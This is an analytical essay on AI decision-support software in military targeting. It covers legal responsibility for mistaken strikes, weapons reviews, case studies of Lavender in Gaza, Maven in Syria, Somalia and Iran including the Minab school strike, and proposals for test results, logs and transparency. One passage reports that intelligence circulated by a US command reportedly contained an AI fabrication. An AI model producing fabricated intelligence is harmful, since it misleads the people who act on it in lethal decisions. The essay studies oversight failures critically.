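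The law has long excused honest mistakes. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed that military necessity required it. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so an officer who sincerely mistook a water tanker for a launcher would probably not be guilty. In the Galić case, however, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could also be enough, so an officer who knew that nobody had tested the software on such terrain and approved the strike without checking would have a weaker defence.

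The doubt rule gives armed forces an awkward incentive to hide the software's uncertainty from their officers, because doing so could reduce the officers' doubts. An officer whose screen shows "launcher 74%, cargo truck 16%" has a recorded reason to doubt, but she may have none if it shows only "launcher".

The duty to verify should prevent this, since it requires both those who plan attacks and those who approve them to look for information, not just act on what they already know. The officer can't be expected to test a model, but the commander who adopts it can ask for the test results. If the testers know that accuracy drops sharply when the camera points straight down, the armed force has that information, and it would be strange if the force could make it "unavailable" by not passing it on. Whoever failed to ask for the information, or to send it, would bear more of the blame than the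 officer.

A mistake may also be unforeseeable. Holland Michel warns that people could call harm from a system's hidden assumptions "blameless", like the malfunction of a missile's fuse. The comparison is fair only if the armed force took as much care with the software as it would with the fuse. He also cites research indicating that people are probably worse at spotting a system's errors when they don't expect to be held accountable for them, so excusing ignorance too readily could lead people to miss more errors.

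### Do weapons reviews cover the software?

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to examine whether the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. These reviews would be a natural time to ask about the software's limits, but a program that only recommends targets isn't obviously a weapon or a means of warfare.

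Zhou and Greipl argue that a review should cover decision support software if it forms part of a weapon system or of how a force expects to use the weapon. They also say states should consider reviewing all AI decision support for the use of force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice", which suggests they don't think the law clearly requires it. On a broad reading, a staff that bombs from a computer-generated list has adopted a new method of warfare, so the review should cover the list.

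A review designed for missiles would need changes to suit targeting software. The same software may be lawful for finding ships but unsuitable for identifying fighters in a city, so reviewers have to consider particular uses. Zhou and Greipl also want them to consider how people interact with the software and the pressure to decide faster. A model that engineers retrain every month may behave differently after its review, which is one reason they suggest restricting systems that keep learning during use.

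### If only people can err, who answers?

Holland Michel is right, as a matter of law, that the people err and not the machine, because a program has no legal duties to breach. He notes in the ICRC report that only a human can make a decision, even if the decision is to do exactly what the software proposes. An officer therefore can't defend herself by saying that the system chose the target.

This doesn't guarantee that anyone is culpable. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked any long vehicle under netting as a launcher, which was reasonable for the region they knew. The testers used images from the same region, the commander trusted the tests, and the officer trusted the label. All of them contributed to the destruction of the water tanker, but perhaps none did anything that a court would punish. Holland Michel calls this an accountability gap, like the one that lawyers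 fear with autonomous weapons. Responsibility may be divided among so many people that nobody is held to account, or it may fall entirely on the officer, for failures she couldn't have detected. Developers are further from the strike and harder to hold responsible, and some countries may shield military contractors from liability.

The gap is older than AI, since few intelligence mistakes have ever led to prosecutions. The law of war makes states responsible for violations by their armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further for autonomous weapons, with "war torts" that would make a state pay for serious harm without proof of a crime. A similar rule for decision-support software could compensate the tanker's owner. But unless someone had recorded what the software relied on, neither he nor the next officer to see the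 same label would learn why it had marked his truck.

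## What recent wars show about the person who approves

The water tanker example is invented, so nobody disputes its facts. Real strikes are harder to judge because the armed forces that hold the records rarely publish them. Israel's war in Gaza, the early American use of Maven in Syria and Somalia, and the 2026 American campaign against Iran have left enough evidence to examine. The same questions apply to each: what did the software produce, what did the approver know about its limits, how long did the review take, could that review have caught a mistake, and what remains unproven?

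### Gaza: scores for buildings and people

Israel's army has been fairly open about Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), one of its two best-known targeting systems, which proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, told an Israeli newspaper that Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The army said in November 2023 that Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the aim is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. However, a match is weak evidence that the recommendation is correct if the analyst saw it before making her own identification.

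Lavender is the more disputed system, because it identifies people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI in choosing targets. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

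According to these officers, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. The army didn't require reviewers to examine the intelligence behind the score. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,500 shifts at 20 minutes each.

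Such a check can catch only women marked by mistake. Suppose 10 of every 100 marked people are not militants, and two of those ten are women. The reviewer removes the two women and leaves eight wrong names among 98, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. Approval multiplies the odds that a name is right by only 1.25. The check can't catch a man who is a policeman, is related to a militant, or has inherited a militant's phone, all of which the officers listed among Lavender's typical mistakes.

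The reviewers knew something about the system's limits. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. The accuracy figure is better information than the approvers in the other two cases seem to have had, but reviewers couldn't tell from it which tenth of the names was wrong.

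The 90% accuracy figure may also have been too high. Staff judged the sample by their own idea of who counted as a member, and one officer said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample shared that loose definition, they would have marked some civilians as correct. Another officer said the number of names changed constantly, depending on where the army set the threshold. A sample drawn at one threshold is poor evidence of accuracy for the names added at a lower one. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been on it by mistake.

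A second program, which the officers called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home. Some officers described strikes that hit homes after the man had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there. They also said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. If the man had been marked by mistake, a whole household could die for no military advantage.

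The army denied much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender does and on how analysts used it. Some evidence supports the officers on the first point. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a similar tool that started from known members of a group and found others who resembled them. He said that the army had used it in 2021, but he did not call it Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions. On the second point, the army cited its procedures, while the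 officers described what they said happened in practice. The army could have required independent examination even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name.

The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked, or how many people died because Lavender flagged the wrong person. Nobody outside the army has examined Lavender or the sample. Most of the evidence would fit a weaker version of the army's account, in which some units reviewed names carefully and others didn't.

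Human review has also reportedly caught errors. On Democracy Now!, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf described software that misread an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" and added people to a targeting list before someone caught the mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 about what seems to be the same error, and said the people verifying the translation had missed it and he was there by chance. He also said he had opened a spreadsheet labelled "finals", the only incriminating item in several people's files, and found a list of about a thousand students sitting an exam. A 20-second review leaves out this sort of check.

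### A vehicle near Barisha

Maven's early use is harder to trace, because much of it came to light years later. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi (2026) wrote in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

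Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The American military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was inside or where they were going. The commander had to judge that himself, at night, during a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world. How long he took, what else he could see and what he knew about Maven's error rate are unknown, so nobody can say whether a longer look would have saved the men.

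The case does show how a tool that misses less can lead to harm without making an error. The three men might have driven home if Maven had not picked out the vehicle, though the same detection might have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying Islamic State fighters towards the raid. Better detection gives a commander more decisions to make, and the quality of each is limited by what she can find out about the people she is looking at.

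### Somalia before and after Maven

One raid can't show whether Maven changed the overall toll. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept, an American news site, studied that question in Somalia. They counted strikes and civilian harm in the two years on either side of December 2017, when Maven's AI arrived at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the article, takes that date from Manson.

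The counts come from a database Airwars built from official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media. According to The Intercept (2020), it also draws on internal military documents that journalists obtained under freedom of information law. The table gives the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news site's summary of the article. The last row is deaths divided by strikes.

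| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. If strikes after December 2017 had killed civilians at the earlier rate, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. They killed at least 79, so about 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect deadlier strikes and the other 35 reflect the increase in strikes.

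The change in deadliness could also be chance. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the true share had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would turn up roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be chance, but it has other plausible causes.

Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, strikes there had to meet the "near certainty" standard. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. The period before Maven arrived mixes months under the old rules with months under the new ones, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of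 either the new rules or Maven.

The counts are also open to question. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, published a warning that Airwars' broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, though its examples date from 2024. The two minimum death tolls add up to 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gave 91 deaths as its lower estimate for the whole American campaign since 2007. That estimate includes only reports that Airwars rates as fair or that American forces have confirmed. The total of 104 probably includes weaker reports too, unless Airwars has since revised its ratings.

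American forces had confirmed 5 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars put the number at 91 to 167. If the true number is near Airwars' range, a rise in harm as large as this one might barely appear in the military's records.

To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Without that information, the researcher could look for a country where the rules loosened but Maven wasn't introduced. The Intercept concedes that other factors contributed, and that it is nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from so few disclosed cases. It says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same data also contain no good evidence that Maven increased harm.

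Even less is known about how people in Somalia reviewed Maven's output. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other conflicts, and she wrote that the operational risks of making mistakes were lower there, presumably meaning the risks to the Americans.

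Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but did not address the numbers. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

In March 2026, a military spokesperson said that the United States had "no way of knowing" whether particular American airstrikes in February 2024 had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). One of those strikes killed a student, and in late 2024 the military accepted that it had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. An official had earlier said that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The two statements about AI are consistent if the military knew that it was using Maven across the campaign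 but kept no record of its use in each strike. Without such records, an armed force can't measure whether its approvers catch the software's mistakes.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

Maven was once an experiment at a remote base. In the 2026 war with Iran, it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared the first day's strikes beforehand, so that interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target.

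Accounts differ on what the software did. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. It also recommended weapons, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. If the report of legal assessment is true, it matters a great deal, because the software would have drafted an argument that a lawyer was supposed to test.

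*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives Claude a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites such as bases come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Both accounts can be true, because software may rank a site for the first day of strikes that a person put on the list ten years earlier. That seems to be what happened at Minab.

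### The school at Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, as Livingstone reported, and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

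Early accounts of the strike on a school in Iran disagreed about the intended target. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, or that the intended target was an arms depot in the same area, according to an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within two weeks, a preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

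The table lists the times when someone might have saved the school. Most come from the Bloomberg investigation and an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The warnings about old records come from CNN, as relayed in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

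| When | What happened | Why it didn't protect the school |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders separated the school from the base with walls and its own entrances | The targeting database kept the old entry |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note | The note went into a tool with no link to that database |
| Later years | Staff reviewed the building several more times | Nobody updated the entry |
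| Before the war | Warnings marked some Iranian records as outdated | Commanders reportedly approved some strikes anyway |
| Before the war | Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates | Some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data |
| Before the war | Civilian harm specialists could have examined the site | Central Command had cut its team from ten to one and didn't involve it |

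The software recommended striking the site on the first day. It seems to have added nothing to the identification, which came from a database that dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entries. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction, noting that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

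The approvers apparently misunderstood the system's limits. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to catch stale intelligence, though nobody could explain why they thought it would. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Two people who knew its contracts agreed that the government was responsible, but added that users' understanding often comes to differ from the contract. An officer in that position wrongly believes that the software has checked a record when it has only treated the record as correct.

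The length of the final review is unknown. Officials said that before the attack on Iran, staff using Maven prepared lists of proposed targets in several minutes, a task that used to take hours. This included assessing how each target fitted the aims of the operation, so more than clerical work got faster. Central Command also vetted targets before the war but did not correct the wrong entry. Vetting is an optional step in American doctrine that is supposed to bring up new imagery and disagreements about what a target is.

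A longer review could have caught the error if it had included a recent image. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and Iranian business listings included the school. An approver with ten minutes and access to either source would have had a good chance of stopping the strike. An approver who spent an hour on the database entry alone would have learned only that the site was listed as a naval facility.

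### Why checking a stale record isn't control

Suppose a conscientious officer checked the Minab target. She correctly confirmed that the coordinates matched the entry, that the entry described a Revolutionary Guard facility, that such facilities were on the approved list and that the weapon suited the building. The missiles hit their intended target, so nothing malfunctioned.

She approved the strike without controlling what it hit. She checked the recommendation against the record that had produced it, so her check could not reveal a mistake in that record. To find the error, she needed evidence that could have contradicted the record, such as a new photograph or a phone call. She probably also didn't know that the system assumed the building had not changed.

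The people who maintain the database didn't have control earlier in the process either, because the knowledge and the power to act belonged to different people. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed but could not stop a strike that nobody had yet planned. The commander who could stop it in 2026 didn't have the note. Although both were part of the chain of human decisions, the chain couldn't respond to the fact that the building was full of children.

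Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that some Iranian records in the targeting systems carried warnings and that senior commanders approved strikes regardless. Two of them said that commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. If it is right, the commanders had been told about the uncertainty, and the failure was in how they used that information. A defence of honest mistake would also be much weaker.

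### People or software?

Former military officials told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame for Minab. People had failed to notice or record the new walls, and the database was wrong before Maven existed. The officials also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare every new satellite image with older ones, and even an internet search could have turned up the school.

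The first half of this is mostly right. Without Maven, the old record could have led to the same strike, as outdated records did long before AI. In some cases in the mid-2010s, American targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Still, human error doesn't rule out the software as a contributing cause, because people decided how much to rely on it. Staff who believed that Maven would flag old data had a reason to look less closely, and a planning tool that cuts hours of work to minutes leaves people less time to notice an outdated record. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned Albergotti of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

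Some evidence supports the claim that AI would have caught the error. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and search for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. The technology was therefore probably capable, or nearly capable, of such a check in February. But nobody had built it into the process, and Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for the image comparison that was already available. As with the analyst's note, the means of catching the mistake may have existed without being used.

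CNN's report is the main difficulty for this argument. If commanders overrode warnings on outdated records, a better warning would not have been enough.

### The state of the inquiry

Admiral Cooper ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. According to the earlier Bloomberg report, the general submitted his findings in April, and Central Command was still reviewing them in June. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By September, officials were describing the investigation as nearly complete.

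In mid-October, people familiar with the matter said that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The officials had not made a final decision on timing, and the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Members of Congress were pressing for the report's release.

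The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. In July President Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission, whose findings are not binding, concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school and a separate strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

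Most of what is known about Minab therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished report. They may have had reasons to stress the old database or the staff cuts rather than their own colleagues' decisions. Their accounts agree on the outdated record and the unconnected note, and satellite images support what they say about the walls. There is much less evidence of how much Maven contributed, chiefly the officials' judgement that some staff relied on it too heavily.

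### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

People who expect AI to protect civilians often compare it with self-driving cars. Albergotti argues that these cars have some horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers, and that the public may similarly judge automated weapons by single disasters even if they prove safer overall. The comparison is a reasonable warning against drawing conclusions from Minab alone, but it is weak evidence that AI protects civilians. Regulators can count car crashes and miles driven, but the public has no reliable count of mistakes in AI-assisted strikes and, outside a few campaigns, no list of which strikes used AI.

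There is little direct evidence on either side. Palantir gave no figures when it said that its software helps to protect civilians. In Somalia, harm rose after Maven arrived, but the data can't separate the possible causes. Maven is reportedly less accurate than human analysts, but what matters is whether people make fewer fatal mistakes with the software than without it, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

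Faster targeting can increase total deaths even if it is more accurate, because it allows more strikes. Strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep total deaths the same. In some wars a faster campaign may end sooner and kill fewer people overall, but nobody has produced evidence of this from these three.

The best case for AI is in a narrower job, looking for reasons not to strike. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In June the Pentagon announced a project to use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for such checks. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing the database with public sites such as Google Maps and sending any anomaly to a person.

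Mistakes do less harm when a program checks targets than when it nominates them. Suppose a list has 3,000 targets, 60 of them based on outdated records, and a program flags 90% of the outdated records and 5% of the sound ones. It will produce 54 correct flags and 147 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags will be right. That would be appalling for a program that nominates people to attack. Here, a false flag takes an analyst perhaps 20 minutes to check, and all 201 flags would take about eight shifts. The staff would find 54 places like the school at Minab before anyone fired at them.

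The program would miss the other six, leaving them among 2,799 targets with no flag. An officer who took the lack of a flag as clearance would make the same assumption as the staff who expected Maven to catch old data.

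## What transparency would require, and from whom

When a checking program raises no flag on a target, an officer is likely to take that as clearance unless someone has told her what the program looks for and what it tends to miss. She needs a few facts about that one target within minutes, and publishing the program's source code wouldn't help her. Her commander needs test results before the campaign begins, inspectors need records afterwards, and the public needs enough information to judge whether the policy works. People arguing about military secrecy often treat these audiences as one, although a disclosure that suits one may be useless or dangerous for another.

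### What each audience needs

An officer reviewing a nomination needs to know what evidence produced it, how old that evidence is, whether the case resembles the training data, and what remains unknown about the target.

Even the age of the evidence is harder to show than it sounds. At Minab, showing the officer the date of the last review would have falsely reassured her, because staff kept reviewing the building without correcting the entry. She needed the date of the newest image that anyone had compared with the entry.

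Software can often detect whether a case resembles its training data, even when it can't determine whether its label is right. If testers never tilted the camera more steeply than 45 degrees and the current footage was shot at 70, the screen can show both numbers. This would have warned users in the Air Force test, where the new sensor pointed almost straight down. Unknowns are easy to leave out. A blank beside "civilians nearby" could mean that an analyst looked ten minutes ago and saw none, or that nobody looked, and the officer has to be able to tell which.

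The commander and the legal adviser need test results for each setting, the threshold and the name of whoever set it, and the main assumptions with the conditions under which they fail. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab inquiry would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A lawyer can judge this before a strike only if she has the test results. She also needs to know about changes, because if the staff lowers the threshold from 80% to 60% in the third week of a war, the target list will no longer be the one she approved in the first week.

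Legislators and inspectors need logs, rejection and error rates, and incident reports. A useful log entry would include the software version, the inputs, the output exactly as the officer saw it, the threshold in force, any second source she opened, the times at which she opened the file and made her decision, and her reason. At 5 megabytes an entry, most of it a still image, 5,000 nominations a day would take up about 25 gigabytes, or 9 terabytes a year. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, so storage limits don't justify failing to keep these logs.

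An inspector could estimate the error rate without re-examining every strike. If she checked a random sample of 400 of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran and found that 40 had hit the wrong target, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. Finding out what each strike had hit would be difficult, so incident reports should include mistakes that someone caught in time.

The public needs the policy, aggregate figures and the findings of inquiries. At present it learns much of this by chance, for example through court cases. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn declaration in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), he stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

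### "92% accurate" and a usable statement

Suppose a company truthfully advertises a vehicle detector as "92% accurate". In this invented example, testers showed the detector 2,000 vehicles, half of them military, and it classified 1,840 correctly. The table breaks the results down by setting. It also shows the share of vehicles flagged as military that would actually be military in places where military vehicles are rare or fairly common, which the company's brochure omits.

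| Setting | Vehicles tested | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Flags that are right if 1 vehicle in 100 is military | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 1,200 | 95% | 2% | 32% | 84% |
| Farmland | 600 | 88% | 8% | 10% | 55% |
| Town | 200 | 62% | 20% | 3% | 26% |

The headline accuracy figure depends on the mix of test images. A company that tested the software only in the desert could truthfully advertise it as 96.5% accurate, but if it had tested the same software only in towns, the figure would be 71%.

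A commander could use a page like the following one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Picks out vehicles in drone footage for a person to examine. A flag alone is not grounds for an attack. |
| Tests | An army test unit, not the supplier, tested version 3.2 in March. Results by setting are in the table above. |
| Weakest result | Towns. The sample was small, so the detector may flag anywhere from 52% to 71% of military vehicles there and from 13% to 29% of civilian ones. |
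| Not tested | Snow, night, camera angles steeper than 45 degrees, decoys. |
| Threshold | Shows vehicles with scores above 80%. The corps targeting officer set this on 4 May and must tell the legal adviser before changing it. |
| Known assumptions | A long vehicle under netting is military. This fails where farmers cover water tankers. |
| Known failures | In exercises it repeatedly flagged grain lorries with raised hoppers. |
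| Unknown | Which other features the model relies on, and how it responds to anything the enemy has built since March. |
| Required check | Unlabelled footage first, then one source that doesn't depend on the same camera. |
| Expiry | 30 September, or the next time engineers retrain the model. |

The officer would see much less. For the truck beside the warehouse, her screen might read: "Possible military vehicle. Filmed 6 minutes ago at 70 degrees; tested only up to 45. Farmland. No second source." She can act on each item, for instance by asking for a lower pass or telephoning someone who knows the farms.

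This information gives a commander a reason to refuse to use the detector in towns, which the 92% figure did not, but it does not make the detector more accurate. The page also makes named people accountable. If the targeting officer lowers the threshold without telling the lawyer, an inspector can find out who did it and when.

### What existing rules and guidance ask for

The ICRC's recommendations, published alongside Holland Michel's report, come closest to requiring such a page. The ICRC wants design features, operating procedures and technical standards that let users understand and challenge a system's outputs, taking account of uncertainties, assumptions and biases "in the circumstances of use". Users should be able to check an output against another source and have time to deliberate. No armed force has to follow these recommendations, and they describe what the user must be able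 to do without specifying what the screen must show.

CSET's 2025 report is more practical, because it addresses commanders who already have the software. It recommends that they consider whether the system's scope is well defined, whether the training data support its conclusions, and how the people and the machine perform together in a given setting, and then set the time, place and context in which staff may use it. It also recommends an examination for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification for units, and a responsible AI officer in each unit to record flaws and mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. These measures would give commanders and inspectors much of what they need. They would do less for an officer judging a particular truck on her screen, because a certificate covers the unit and the software, not individual targets.

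The Pentagon has similar guidance, a 2021 memo that sets out six tenets for building AI responsibly, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report on how well the tenets work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

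Ten projects are too few to support firm conclusions about the full 300. Even if the GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage. The staffing figures are firmer. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are set out in a memo, not a department instruction, so a project can ignore them without breaking a rule.

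Other American policies have both supported and weakened testing. The defence policy act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, with department-wide guidelines for buying future ones, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If that framework required results for each setting, it could produce something like the page above for every model. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The administration also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order whose accompanying framework required agencies to test high-impact uses of AI and assess their risks. A testing standard is of little use without people to carry out the tests, so the cuts may matter more than the new framework.

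A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, sets out how teams should put Britain's principles for responsible use of AI into practice. NATO has followed up its own principles with work on a certification standard, which its Data and AI Review Board began in 2023. Neither set of principles specifies what should appear beside a target label or requires anyone to list assumptions.

Suppliers hold records that an armed force would need to write such a page. They know which data they trained a model on, how they labelled it, what their own tests found and what changed between versions. Some of this reaches the customer in a model card, like those NGA requires. After Minab, however, Palantir and officials disagreed about whether staff should have expected Maven to catch old data. A contract can settle this in advance by naming who checks the age of records, and a line on the operator's screen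 can tell users who that is.

The most useful existing rule on record-keeping may be a general one. The National Archives has advised federal agencies to keep AI inputs and results as records if they rely on them in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. On a plain reading, this covers a target recommendation that an officer acts on. Yet the military couldn't say whether particular strikes in 2024 had used AI.

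### What Congress asked after Minab

Members of Congress have mostly asked for inquiries and their findings. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the leading Democrats on the committees that oversee intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, wrote to Hegseth and to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They asked for inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access when investigating two incidents, and for greater public disclosure of the findings. The incidents were Minab and an operation to intercept a ship, which the military called off after Special Operations Command Pacific circulated intelligence that reportedly contained an AI fabrication. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

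Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised the same incidents in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his own use of chatbots. They asked how the White House keeps AI inputs and outputs, what its supplier contracts require and how it detects violations, and requested a briefing by 11 November. In October, more than 70 House Democrats asked about a strike on 1 September that killed five people and wounded over 70 at a wedding gathering in Kuhestak, Iran. They also complained that the findings on Minab were still unpublished, according to Common Dreams' *70+ House Democrats Demand Pentagon Accountability for Iran Wedding Massacre*.

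The Pentagon has answered some questions about who decides on a strike, but few about what that person knew. Hegseth told senators in the spring that AI "is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. If so, whoever approves a strike answers for the software's mistakes, which makes it more important to know what the software's makers and testers had told that person.

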